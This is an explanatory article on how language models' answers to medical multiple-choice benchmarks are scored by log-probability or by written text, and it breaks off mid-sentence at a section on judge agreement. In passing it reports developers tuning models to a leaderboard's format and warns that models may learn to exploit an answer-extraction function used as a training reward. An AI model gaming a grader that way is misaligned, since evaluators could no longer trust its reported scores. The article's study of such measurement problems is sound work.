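# Log-probability and text scoring of language models on medical multiple-choice benchmarks

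## How a language model answers a medical exam question

Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, routinely test them on medical exam questions, most of which are multiple-choice. Marking the answers takes an extra step because a language model computes probabilities for what text comes next, and somebody has to turn those probabilities into an A, B, C or D.

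Researchers commonly determine a language model's answer to a multiple-choice medical exam question in one of two ways. *Log-probability scoring* counts the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, without having it write a reply. *Text scoring* has the model write a reply and grades the answer in it. The same model can get different scores on the same questions depending on the method, and researchers disagree about why. Some think the model has knowledge that it fails to express, while others suspect a flaw in the scoring or think the two methods measure different abilities.

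Here is a short made-up question, a good deal easier than a real exam item:

> A 24-year-old woman has had a dry cough and wheeze for three months, worse at night and after running. Her chest X-ray is normal. Breathing tests show narrow airways that open up after she inhales salbutamol. What is the most likely diagnosis?
>
> A. Pneumonia
> B. Asthma
> C. Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease
> D. Pulmonary embolism
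>
> Answer:

The correct option is B. Option C also narrows the airways, but it mostly affects older smokers, and the narrowing doesn't go away with an inhaler.

### Tokens and probabilities

Before a model can process this question, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into *tokens*. These can be words, pieces of words or single characters, depending on the model, as Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explains. Each model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary. The vocabulary of MedGemma, Google's family of open medical models, has 262,000 entries, according to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025). "Asthma" could be one token in one vocabulary and two in another, while the text of option C will normally take several.

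*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) points out that most tokenizers treat a letter at the start of a line as a different token from the same letter after a space. The "B" in the list of options and the "B" that follows "Answer:" may therefore be separate entries in the vocabulary, and an evaluator who looks up the wrong one gets the wrong probability.

Given all the tokens so far (the *prompt*), the model computes one number, a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, then

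$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Every token gets some probability, and together they add up to 1. After the word "Answer:" in the asthma question, a model might give 0.50 to B, 0.30 to C, and 0.05 each to A and D. The last 0.10 goes to everything else, including words like "The" that could open a sentence.

A *log-probability* is the natural logarithm of one of these probabilities. For B it is ln 0.50 = −0.693, and for C it is ln 0.30 = −1.204. Log-probabilities are never above zero, and the closer to zero, the more probable the token. Taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the options, so B still ranks first. The difference between the top two log-probabilities, here 0.511, is the *margin*, a rough measure of how strongly the model favors its top option.

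Logarithms are useful when an answer is longer than one token. The probability of a string of tokens is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Suppose a tokenizer splits "Asthma" into "Asth" and "ma", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.40 and 0.80. The probability of the whole word is then 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition: −0.916 + (−0.223) = −1.139, which is ln 0.32. For a long option, the product can become too small for a computer to represent accurately, and adding logarithms avoids this.

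### From probabilities to a written reply

A model writes one token at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one, adds it to the end of the prompt, and feeds the longer prompt back into the model.

The software then chooses a token using one of two methods. In *greedy decoding*, it takes the most probable token at every step. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) defines the term the same way. In *sampling*, the software draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. With the numbers above, greedy decoding starts the reply with B every time, while sampling starts it with C in about three runs out of ten.

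The *temperature* setting controls how random the draw is. The software divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax, so a low temperature exaggerates the differences between logits. At temperature 1, B leads C by a ratio of 1.67 to 1. At 0.7 the ratio grows to about 2.1 to 1, and as the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) ran MedGemma at temperature 0 for reproducible answers and at 0.7, with the draw limited to the 50 most probable tokens, to get varied reasoning. They also capped each reply at 256 tokens.

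There is no agreed convention for sampling settings. Google's team ran MedGemma at temperature 0 on medical benchmarks but left the other models it tested at their default settings. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 61 models on *Medmarks*, a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, using the settings each developer recommends. This choice is defensible because it is closer to how people use the models, but a second run can give a somewhat different score.

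### Base models, instruction tuning and chain of thought

A *base model* has had only the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token across an enormous amount of text. It has had no specific training in answering people. Its continuation of the asthma question might be a letter, or it might be another exam question, since that is what often comes next in a document full of them. Evaluators therefore often put a few solved examples in front of the question, a practice known as *few-shot* prompting. (*Zero-shot* means no examples.)

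An *instruction-tuned model* has had further training to follow requests and hold conversations. MedGemma was first trained to imitate a larger instruction-tuned "teacher" model on medical questions, including the training portions of MedQA and MedMCQA, two of the benchmarks below. It was then trained with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more probable. The MedGemma team describes this whole stage as turning knowledge the model had already acquired into usable capabilities. A similar idea underlies the claim that models know more than they write.

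An instruction-tuned model tends to answer the asthma question in sentences. Instruction tuning also changes the model's probabilities, since the text comes from them, but it doesn't necessarily improve them for exam purposes. In January 2024, Abraham and Adams compared the probabilities that 22 open models gave to the answer letters in *Evaluating the Medical Knowledge of Open LLMs*, and found that the chat versions mostly did no better than the base versions.

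*Chain of thought* is reasoning that the model writes before its final answer. For the asthma question, it might write that the wheeze comes and goes, that the inhaler reverses the narrowing, and that this fits asthma better than C, and only then write "B". Every token the model writes becomes part of the prompt for the next one, so by the final letter, the probabilities of A, B, C and D may be quite different from what they were right after "Answer:".

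Researchers originally had to prompt models to reason step by step. An early medical study, *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* (2022), tried five such prompts on OpenAI's InstructGPT, but asking only for the answer worked better on average. Developers have since trained models to reason step by step without being prompted to, as Nananukul and Kejriwal note in *From Small to Large* (2026), so the earlier result is now mostly of historical interest.

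### The three main benchmarks

| Benchmark | Where the questions come from | What an item asks | Choices | Questions researchers usually score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (English) | US medical licensing exam, real and mock tests | Usually the diagnosis or the right next step for one patient | 4 (a 5-option version exists) | 1,273 (test set) |
| MedMCQA | Indian postgraduate medical entrance exams | Usually a single fact | 4 | 4,183 (validation set) |
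| PubMedQA | Abstracts of published studies | Whether the study's results support a yes to its own question | yes, no, maybe | 500 (test set) or all 1,000 with expert labels |

**MedQA** is the benchmark that headlines tend to quote. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, gathered 12,723 English questions, along with larger sets from mainland China and Taiwan. They split the English questions at random into 10,178 for training, 1,272 for development and 1,273 for testing. A typical item is well over a hundred tokens long, but the answer options average 3.5 tokens. In one item, a 27-year-old man has pain on urination after unprotected sex on holiday. His urine contains white blood cells, but a culture grows nothing, and the answer is *Chlamydia trachomatis*.

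The four-option format exists partly because of copyright. To stay within fair use, Jin and colleagues shuffled the options and deleted one wrong option from each question at random. The five-option version is also used, and Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024) tested models on both in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*. Random guessing scores 25% with four options and 20% with five, so a "MedQA" score is ambiguous without the number of options, even if the reader knows how the evaluator read the answers. The four-option test set remains standard. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), for example, tests 28 model set-ups on all 1,273 questions.

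**MedMCQA** (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) is much bigger, with 193,155 questions across 21 subjects, including anatomy, pharmacology and surgery. Its questions are also much shorter, averaging about 14 tokens in the validation set, so they usually have no patient story, and many just test recall of a fact. The answers to the 6,150 official test questions aren't public, so nearly everyone reports results on the 4,183 validation questions. Some use fewer, such as Nananukul and Kejriwal, who scored a sample of 1,000 to match an earlier evaluation.

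**PubMedQA** (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) takes its questions from the titles of research papers rather than from an exam. One example is whether taking statins before heart bypass surgery reduces atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The model is given the question and the paper's abstract without its conclusion, and must answer yes, no or maybe, so the benchmark tests reading more than memory. The correct answer is "yes" for 55.2% of the 1,000 labelled questions, "no" for 33.8% and "maybe" for 11.0%. A model that always answers "yes" therefore scores about 55%, compared with 78.0% for a single human annotator. Because the choices are words, there are no option letters to compare unless the evaluator adds them.

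### Two readings of the same answer

Under log-probability scoring, the evaluator stops the model at "Answer:" and compares the probabilities of the options. In the question about the woman with the wheeze, B has a probability of 0.50 and C has 0.30, so the evaluator records B as the model's answer.

Under text scoring, the evaluator lets the model write a response, such as "The most likely diagnosis is asthma, so the answer is B." A program or a second model then picks out the answer, a step called *answer extraction*, and records B.

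An evaluator can use both the generated text and the log-probabilities. *TCMQA* (2026), a benchmark on traditional Chinese medicine, took both readings from the same greedy reply of at most 16 tokens. It searched the text for option letters and separately recorded which letter had the highest log-probability at the first token. Jeong and colleagues also used both greedy text and a comparison of the letters' probabilities when they tested medical models without fine-tuning them. Reporting both takes very little extra work when the model's probabilities are available, but many companies that sell access to a model don't expose them.

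### "MedQA accuracy" without a method

Publications often report scores without stating how the model's answers were read. Hugging Face's *The Open Medical-LLM Leaderboard* (2024) announced a public ranking of medical models but defined accuracy only as the percentage of correct answers. To learn how answers were scored, a reader had to know that the ranking used a software package called the Language Model Evaluation Harness, which scored MedQA and MedMCQA by comparing the log-probabilities of the answer letters. Abraham and Adams, who had added the medical tasks to the package, did explain this method.

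The Open Medical LLM Leaderboard then listed these scores next to results for GPT-4 and Google's Med-PaLM 2 copied from those models' papers. Abraham and Adams made a similar comparison, putting the best open model within 9.7% of Med-PaLM 2, and acknowledged that the proprietary models had benefited from more sophisticated prompting. The 9.7% gap therefore reflects differences in both the models and the test procedures, and the published numbers don't show how much each contributes.

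The same model can get different scores in different papers. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) reports an accuracy of 64.4% for the original MedGemma 4B on four-option MedQA. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested the same model and reported 78.1% across four pooled benchmarks: the three above and MedBullets, a set of practice cases on which every model they tested scored at least 5.5 points lower than on MedQA. Even if MedGemma 4B had matched their best model on MedMCQA and PubMedQA, it would have needed about 74% on MedQA to reach 78.1% overall, roughly ten points more than Google's figure. The set-ups must have differed, whether in the prompt, the answer extraction or the service that hosted the model, but the headline figures don't show which.

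In an older case, Hugging Face did find the cause. Users had noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored far lower on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, on Hugging Face's leaderboard than in Meta's paper, so Hugging Face reran the test with three different programs. The largest LLaMA model scored 0.637 when it had to write the letter of its answer, 0.636 when the program compared the probabilities of the four letters, and 0.488 when the program compared the probabilities of the complete options, letter and wording together. A rival model, Falcon 40B, scored lower than LLaMA with the first two programs but higher with the third. The large gap was between two kinds of log-probability scoring, so the term "log-probability" alone doesn't fully identify the scoring method.

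Gu and colleagues found the same sort of disagreement in published scores on a school science test, and they call a benchmark score stated without further detail "generally uninterpretable". Such scores are still common. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined more than 100,000 public results on medical and other benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test was missing. Temperature was missing in 93.9% of cases and the limit on reply length in 95.6%. Those two settings matter mainly when a model generates text, so reporting them would have hinted at which method the evaluator used. Where a developer and an outside group had both published results for the same model and benchmark, the outside groups reported 16.6% of these basic settings on average, and the developers reported none.

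## Scoring by log-probability

Log-probability scoring covers several rules. They differ in whether the evaluator scores an option's letter, its wording or both, and in whether the prompt lists the options. Some also correct for an option's length or for how common its wording is. Any of these choices can change which answer the evaluator records.

### Letter scoring

In *letter scoring*, the prompt $x$ contains the question and the lettered options and ends with "Answer:". The evaluator looks up the log-probability of each letter as the next token and takes the letter with the highest:

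$$\text{answer} = \arg\max_{\ell \in \{A, B, C, D\}} \log P(\ell \mid x)$$

In the asthma question, B scores higher (−0.693) than C (−1.204). Each letter is a single token, so answer length doesn't affect the scores. The model also sees all four options, as an exam candidate would. But it must match the right diagnosis to the right letter, which weaker models often can't do.

### Option-text scoring

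In *option-text scoring*, the evaluator scores the words of each option. The prompt is usually just the question and "Answer:", and the evaluator tries each option in turn as the continuation. For an option $a$ made of $m$ tokens, the score is the sum of their log-probabilities:

$$S_{\text{sum}}(a) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \log P(a_j \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{j-1})$$

Suppose that option B, "Asthma", is one token with a log-probability of −2.0, and option C, "Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease", is three tokens at −0.9 each. (A real tokenizer would probably need at least four for C.) B then scores −2.0 and C scores −2.7, so B wins.

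The sum favors short options, since each extra token can only lower the total. The usual remedy is to divide by the number of tokens:

$$S_{\text{mean}}(a) = \frac{S_{\text{sum}}(a)}{m}$$

C now scores −0.9 while B stays at −2.0, so C becomes the selected answer. The division alone changed the result from right to wrong, since the model's probabilities are the same as before.

Averaging introduces its own bias in favor of set phrases, which are common in medical options. After "Chronic obstructive", the next words are almost always "pulmonary disease". A more realistic split of C's −2.7 would therefore be −2.5 for the first token and −0.1 for each of the other two, which gives the same mean of −0.9. The two predictable tokens raise the average even though they carry almost no information about whether the diagnosis fits the patient.

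Token counts also vary with the tokenizer, so some evaluators divide by the number of characters or bytes instead. Dividing by characters, "Asthma" scores −2.0/6 = −0.33 and option C scores −2.7/37 = −0.07, so C wins again. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues describe these variants in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024). They develop the Language Model Evaluation Harness, the package that the Open Medical LLM Leaderboard uses.

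Dividing log-probability by character count makes little sense when the options are single common words. Gu and colleagues noticed that it slightly raised some models' scores on a yes/no benchmark because "yes" is one character longer than "no". PubMedQA is more susceptible because its options also include "maybe". If a model gives "yes", "no" and "maybe" log-probabilities of −0.9, −1.2 and −1.4, dividing by 3, 2 and 5 characters gives −0.30, −0.60 and −0.28, which moves "maybe" from last place to first.

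### Surface form competition

An option can also lose because it is worded unusually. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, illustrate this with the question of what a human should use to submerge himself in water. The options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A language model may well put most of its probability on "Bathtub", a good answer that isn't listed, leaving so little for "Whirlpool bath" that "Puddle" can beat it. They use the term *surface form competition* for the way different wordings of the same idea compete for probability. Drug names could cause the same problem in medicine. "Albuterol" and "salbutamol" are the same drug, and a model trained mostly on American text may favor "albuterol" when the exam uses "salbutamol".

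Their correction compares how probable the wording is with the question and without it:

$$S_{\text{PMI}}(a) = \log P(a \mid x) - \log P(a \mid u)$$

The prompt $u$ is short and omits the question. PMI stands for pointwise mutual information, a measure of how much more probable the question makes the answer. If an answer's wording is rare in general, both terms are low and the effect of the rarity largely cancels. Gu and colleagues use only "Answer:" as $u$. Holtzman and colleagues prefer a phrase suited to the task, such as "? the answer is:", and call the result *domain conditional PMI*.

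In the asthma example, C's log-probability is 0.7 lower than B's, so B is about twice as probable ($e^{0.7} \approx 2$). C therefore overtakes B if its wording, without the question, is less than half as probable as "Asthma", which is very likely for such a long phrase. The table assumes that, without the question, the log-probabilities are −8.0 for B and −10.0 for C.

| Rule | B. Asthma | C. Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | Recorded answer |
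|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | −0.69 | −1.20 | B |
| Wording, sum | −2.0 | −2.7 | B |
| Wording, mean per token | −2.0 | −0.9 | C |
| Wording, mean per character | −0.33 | −0.07 | C |
| Wording, PMI | 6.0 | 7.3 | C |

All three corrections get this question wrong, but its numbers are invented, so it can't show which rule works best in practice. Holtzman and colleagues tested the rules on general benchmarks. On OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, the largest GPT-3 model scored 33.2% with the sum, 43.8% with the mean and 58.0% with PMI. Ignoring the question and picking the option with the most probable wording scored 10.6%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so the correct answers in OpenBookQA tend to have unusual wording, which PMI corrects for. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the right ending for a passage, the same model scored 57.6% with the sum, 77.2% with the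 mean and 53.5% with PMI.

Gu and colleagues found a similar split when they compared the rules on 15 base models. PMI was best for all 15 on OpenBookQA, while dividing by the number of characters was best for all 15 on HellaSwag. On MMLU, which includes some medical subjects, PMI was best for eight models and dividing by the number of characters was best for seven. Neither team tested MedQA or MedMCQA, so there is no strong reason to prefer one correction for those benchmarks.

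Surface form competition also has a limit, as *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows. Let $G_\ell$ be the set of all wordings that mean the same as option $\ell$, including the option itself. The total amount of competition is then

$$\text{SFC} = \sum_{\ell} \big( P(G_\ell \mid x) - P(\ell \mid x) \big)$$

The probability an option loses to competition can't exceed the total probability outside the listed options. If that total is smaller than the gap between the top two options, competition can't have changed the answer. With letter scoring, the four letters in the asthma question share 0.90, which leaves 0.10 outside, and B leads C by 0.20. Even if all of the 0.10 belonged to C, B would still win.

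The question fails the test under option-text scoring. "Asthma" has a probability of 0.135 and option C has 0.067, a gap of 0.068. If C ranks second, A and D have at most 0.067 each, so at least 66% of the probability is on other wordings. Some of that could be on "bronchial asthma" and some on "COPD", so the evaluator would have to add up the probabilities of each diagnosis's wordings to know which diagnosis the model favored.

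### Letters or wording

Strong models usually score higher when the method compares the probabilities of the answer letters, while weak models usually score higher when it compares those of the answers' wording. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, Gu and colleagues measured 93.7% for Llama 3 70B with letters and 69.0% with wording. The eight weakest of their 15 models scored close to chance with letters but above it with wording. Early in the training of OLMo-7B, its letter scores on MMLU were random while its wording scores were already informative. Its letter scores began to rise above chance after about 400 billion training tokens.

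Biderman and colleagues report a starker case, in which GPT-NeoX-20B, an open base model, got 72.4% on easy school science questions when answers were scored by their wording and 26.5% when they were scored by letter. They note that if letter scoring had been the standard when researchers first tested such models, people might have concluded that the training data was worthless.

Letter scoring also did well outside science exams. In *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust*, Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested four models on questions about irony, metaphor and other indirect language. Letter scoring worked best for three of them, and written answers did slightly better for the fourth. But no method was best on every type of question, and the authors warn that researchers could therefore choose the one that makes their results look good.

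### Two meanings of "cloze"

In language teaching, a cloze test is a text with missing words for the student to fill in. Papers on language models use the term in two incompatible ways.

In *OLMES*, Gu and colleagues use "cloze" to mean scoring the wording of each option without listing the options in the prompt, a format they trace to OpenAI's 2020 evaluation of GPT-3. Biderman and colleagues use the word the same way. Sadanandan and Behzadan, however, use "cloze scoring" to mean comparing the next-token log-probabilities of A, B, C and D, which is letter scoring. Their MedGemma results come from this method, so a reader who knows the term from *OLMES* would misread them.

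Scoring an answer's wording and scoring its letter can lead to opposite conclusions. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) measures how small models change after *quantization*, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. One test gave SmolLM2-1.7B a set of 2,000 questions, each pairing a correct answer with a made-up one. After 4-bit quantization, the model's accuracy rose by 9.8 points when answers were scored by the mean log-probability of their wording. It rose by 0.8 points when they were scored by the sum, which was not statistically significant, and fell by 13.6 points when they were scored by letter. Part of that fall came from the order of the options, but accuracy still fell by 7.3 points when averaged over two orders.

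Across all the models, accuracy changes after quantization measured by answer wording correlated at only 0.10 with those measured by answer letter. Even with random noise, the correlation could have been about 0.77. So "cloze accuracy improved after quantization" could be true under only one of the two meanings of "cloze".

### The 2023 leaderboard dispute

In 2023, a dispute over LLaMA's MMLU score on the Open LLM Leaderboard made these differences widely known. It involved three programs. The program from MMLU's creators at Berkeley used letter scoring. HELM, from Stanford, had the model write the letter. The Harness, which the leaderboard ran, summed the log-probabilities of the letter and the answer text together, as in "B. Asthma". Its prompt also differed slightly, omitting the line that named the subject and adding "Choices:" above the options.

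Hugging Face ran all three on eight models:

| Model | HELM (writes the letter) | Berkeley (letter probabilities) | Harness, January 2023 (letter plus wording) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 0.637 | 0.636 | 0.488 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.583 | 0.584 | 0.457 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.571 | 0.558 | 0.527 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.471 | 0.470 | 0.377 |
| LLaMA 7B | 0.339 | 0.351 | 0.342 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.278 | 0.254 | 0.350 |
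| RedPajama 7B | 0.275 | 0.269 | 0.340 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 0.256 | 0.262 | 0.333 |

Falcon 40B came third with both letter methods and first with the Harness. Falcon 7B came last in the Berkeley column and fifth in the Harness column. GPT-NeoX gained about 7 points with the Harness, which fits the pattern that weak models score poorly with the letter methods.

Contributors then changed the Harness to match the Berkeley program, and Hugging Face began rerunning every model. Biderman and colleagues describe the old method slightly differently, as listing the options in the prompt but scoring only their wording, which they call "hybrid". In their test, Mistral 7B, an open base model, scored 48.3% on MMLU with this method and 58.6% when the answer letters were scored instead.

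According to Biderman and colleagues, some developers fine-tuned their models to fit the leaderboard's format, down to the separator tokens in a particular version of the Harness.

### What evaluation software does now

The Harness's default settings for MMLU now compare the answer letters. For benchmarks that it scores by answer wording, the Harness reports accuracy based on the summed log-probability as "acc" and accuracy based on that sum divided by the answer's length in bytes as "acc_norm". It also offers PMI as an option. When it scores by letter, "acc" and "acc_norm" are the same because every letter is one byte long.

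Its developers say they follow whatever procedure the companies training models agree on, if there is one, because these companies rarely change their habits and often don't let outsiders run the models. Following that procedure makes scores easier to compare, but it also gives the companies being evaluated a lot of influence over the method.

*OLMES* fixes the exact prompt, five solved examples and one length or PMI correction for each benchmark. The evaluator runs both letter scoring and option-text scoring and reports the higher result. This is fair to weak models that can't yet answer by letter, but the higher of two noisy scores will on average be somewhat too high. The reader also needs to know which method produced the reported score.

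When the software joins the prompt and the option, a space in the wrong place can make the tokenizer produce tokens that were rare in the model's training data. To prevent this, the Harness moves any space at the end of the prompt to the start of the option.

### Why evaluators use log-probabilities

The main advantage of scoring by log-probability is that it compares numbers for a fixed set of options, so nobody has to interpret a written answer. The same diagnosis can be written in many ways, and Biderman and colleagues note that the best automatic tools for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing are themselves language models.

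Scoring by log-probability also takes little compute. A language model computes next-token probabilities at every position in a text in a single run, called a *forward pass*. To score an option's wording, the evaluator adds it to the prompt and reads the log-probabilities of its tokens from one pass. Four options therefore need at most four passes. A one-token option needs no extra pass, because the pass for any other option already gives its probability. Letter scoring needs one pass for the whole question, while generating a 256-token reply normally takes 256 passes.

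Log-probability scoring also works on base models, which may not produce anything that looks like an answer. A developer can use it during training to check whether a model is learning medical facts, long before the model can hold a conversation.

Log-probability scores are also more repeatable than sampled text because they involve no random draw, but they can still vary between runs. Gu and colleagues warn that the hardware and the number of questions processed together can flip an answer when two options are nearly tied. Abbas and colleagues found a much larger effect with LLM.int8(), a common 8-bit quantization method. In each of six models, rearranging which questions were processed together changed between 57% and 119% as many answers as the quantization itself did.

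### What the model gets for free

Comparing only the listed options guarantees a valid answer. Hugging Face gives the example of a model whose most probable next token was "Zygote". The Berkeley program still gave the model the point because the correct letter ranked highest among A, B, C and D, whereas HELM would have marked it wrong.

The listed options can have very little probability between them. Suppose a model gives 0.90 to "The", 0.02 to B and 0.01 to C after the asthma question. Letter scoring records B, just as it would if B had 0.50 and C had 0.30. The model might have written "The most likely diagnosis is asthma" or something else, and letter scoring gives full credit in either case. How often the ranking and the written answer disagree is a separate question.

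With log-probability scoring, a model with no medical knowledge averages about 25% on four-option questions, because it can't refuse, go off topic or answer in the wrong format. Hugging Face suggested that this may help weak models too much. Putting solved examples in the prompt narrows the difference between log-probability and text scores, because the model puts more of its probability on the answer letters.

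Option-text scoring reveals less to the model when the prompt doesn't list the options, because the model can't compare them or rule any out. The evaluator still narrows the answer to four continuations out of countless possible ones. Leaving out the list also makes some questions unusable. A model can't interpret "None of the above" without seeing the other options, so Gu and colleagues count such options among the absolute limits of the format.

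### Which companies still return log-probabilities

Anyone who runs an open model such as MedGemma on their own hardware can read all of its probabilities. Evaluators of commercial models can see only the probabilities that the company's interface returns, and for several of the newest models it returns none.

According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, developers can request log-probabilities only when the reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have that setting, so they don't return log-probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have it, so an evaluator can score them by log-probability, but only without the reasoning they would normally do.

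When OpenAI's interface provides log-probabilities, it does so only for the messages that the model writes. These can be enough for letter scoring if the interface also returns the most probable alternatives to the first token and all four letters are among them. They are not enough for option-text scoring, which needs probabilities for wording that the model did not write.

Log-probabilities for alternative tokens haven't always been available. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user found that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the top token's log-probability but gave a server error when asked for two or more alternatives. Another user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, but not from its smaller version. With only the top token, an evaluator can see how probable the model's top answer is but not how close the other options came.

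In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log-probabilities for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service. Users later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that log-probability requests to Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had suddenly stopped working. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug. The reply was that the change was intentional and the 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities. J_Kvt could still get them from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, although a user in the other thread had lost access to them on 2.5 as well.

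In 2024, Biderman and colleagues cited Anthropic's interface as one that didn't provide log-probabilities. They added that when a company withholds log-probabilities, outsiders have to either grade written answers or trust the company's own figures.

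## Scoring by written text

In text scoring, the model writes a reply to a prompt, a program or a second model extracts the option the model chose, and a program checks that option against the answer key. Log-probability scoring has no extraction step. If extraction goes wrong, a model can write the right diagnosis and still get no mark.

The answer key can be wrong too. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *LLMEval-Med*, asked ten licensed physicians to check samples from several medical benchmarks. The physicians judged only 70% of the MedQA sample factually correct, compared with 86% for the team's own benchmark. The team had an interest in that result, and it admits that some medical questions are ambiguous. Errors in the key affect both scoring methods, so they are unlikely to explain why the two differ.

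### Three set-ups called text scoring

Evaluators run text scoring in three quite different ways, and "the model generated its answer" could describe any of them.

Some evaluators ask the model for one letter and nothing else. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, found that they had to state this explicitly. When they simply asked models to choose an option, the models tended to repeat its wording and leave out the letter. Even with the stricter instruction, Google's Gemma 7B usually began with "Answer:". If the reply is a single letter, text scoring with greedy decoding is almost the same as letter scoring.

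Other evaluations show the model the options and let it write freely, usually with some reasoning before the answer. This is closer to how people use a chatbot, but the answer could be anywhere in the reply. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni et al., 2025) describes a trade-off between a strict format, which makes the answer easier to extract, and a free reply, which gives the model room to reason.

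In the options-withheld format, the model sees only the question. For the woman with the wheeze, it would have to come up with "asthma", which is usually harder than picking it from a list. The reply has no letter to extract, so the evaluator has to decide whether it means the same thing as the correct option.

Many multiple-choice exam questions are too vague or have several correct answers once their options are removed. For *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) kept only questions that were specific enough to answer without the options and had a single correct answer. This cut their two general science and knowledge benchmarks by more than half and increased the share of science and engineering questions. A score on the remaining questions therefore isn't directly comparable with a score on the full benchmark.

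### Pattern matching

The simplest way to extract an answer is to have a program search the reply for a pattern, such as "the answer is" followed by a letter. This takes very little compute and always gives the same result for the same reply. But phrasing varies between models, so a pattern that works for one can fail for another.

While building their medical suite, Warner and colleagues found that their early tests marked some correct answers wrong because of the format. Small models and medically fine-tuned ones were the most likely to fail to follow the formatting instructions, and even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when asked for a short answer. A strict pattern could therefore make medical fine-tuning look harmful when it had only made the model worse at formatting.

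They replaced the simple check with a function that cleans up the reply, removing leftover reasoning and evening out punctuation and capitals, and then tries these checks in order:

1. Is the whole reply just an option letter?
2. Does it give the letter followed by the option's wording?
3. Is there an answer near a phrase such as "the answer is" or "in conclusion"?
4. Is there a letter near the end, without a negation such as "not C"?
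5. Does the option's exact wording appear in the first or last sentence, again without a negation nearby?

The function still misses a correct answer in the middle of a paragraph. It also gives no credit for a wrong letter followed by the right wording, which Warner and colleagues list as a known "problem" (their quotation marks). They expect more gaps to appear if developers use the function as a reward in training, because models may learn to exploit it.

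Formatting can also get worse when the task changes. Warner and colleagues gave models a calculator and a code interpreter for a benchmark of medical calculations. They classified 219 cases in which GLM 4.7, a large open model, did worse with the tools. In 46.6% of those cases, the final message had no answer that the scoring program could read.

Molfese and colleagues checked a set of 18 patterns against human readings of the same replies. They concluded that traditional scoring methods often underestimate what models can do.

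### Trained classifiers

A second method is to train a small language model to read replies and label the chosen option. In *My Answer is C* (2024), Wang, Ma and colleagues compared this method with string matching on replies to opinion-survey questions. They labelled 2,070 replies from five models by hand and used most of them to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

| Method | Replies classified correctly |
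|---|---|
| String matching | 55% |
| Mistral 7B, no examples | 35% |
| Mistral 7B, four examples in the prompt | 72% |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on 80 replies | 96% |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on 1,000 replies | 99% |

The 55% for string matching is now mostly of historical interest. The test was probably harsh, because the team left out a sixth model whose replies were easy to match to the options, and the survey questions drew many refusals. The classifier's 99% came from a favorable test, on new replies from the same models to the same survey.

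*Look at the Text* used MMLU as a harder test for classifiers. Two Mistral classifiers trained on 2,000 replies from Llama 2 and Mistral models averaged more than 99% accuracy across six test sets, including replies from Gemma, which they hadn't seen in training. Classifiers trained only on the survey replies still averaged about 97% on MMLU. The lowest score among these was 87.5%, for one classifier on Llama 2's replies to questions with extra options such as "I do not know". The team warns that the classifiers may do worse on models with a very different style. All the models in both comparisons are old, and none wrote the long reasoning that is now common.

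Molfese and colleagues found two other kinds of error in a trained extractor. It sometimes missed a contradiction, such as a reply whose reasoning supports one option but whose final answer is another. It also sometimes solved the question itself and reported its own answer. The second error is worse for a benchmark because it credits the tested model with the extractor's answer.

### Judge models

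A *judge model* is a language model that an evaluator prompts to grade replies. If the prompt includes the reference answer $a$ from the key, the judge only has to decide whether the reply $R$ means the same as $a$. Without the key, it has to decide whether $R$ belongs to $\mathcal{A}_Q$, the set of all correct answers to question $Q$, and it may need to know the answer to do so.

To compare the two, researchers need a measure of agreement that allows for luck. *Cohen's kappa* and the closely related *Scott's pi* both have the form

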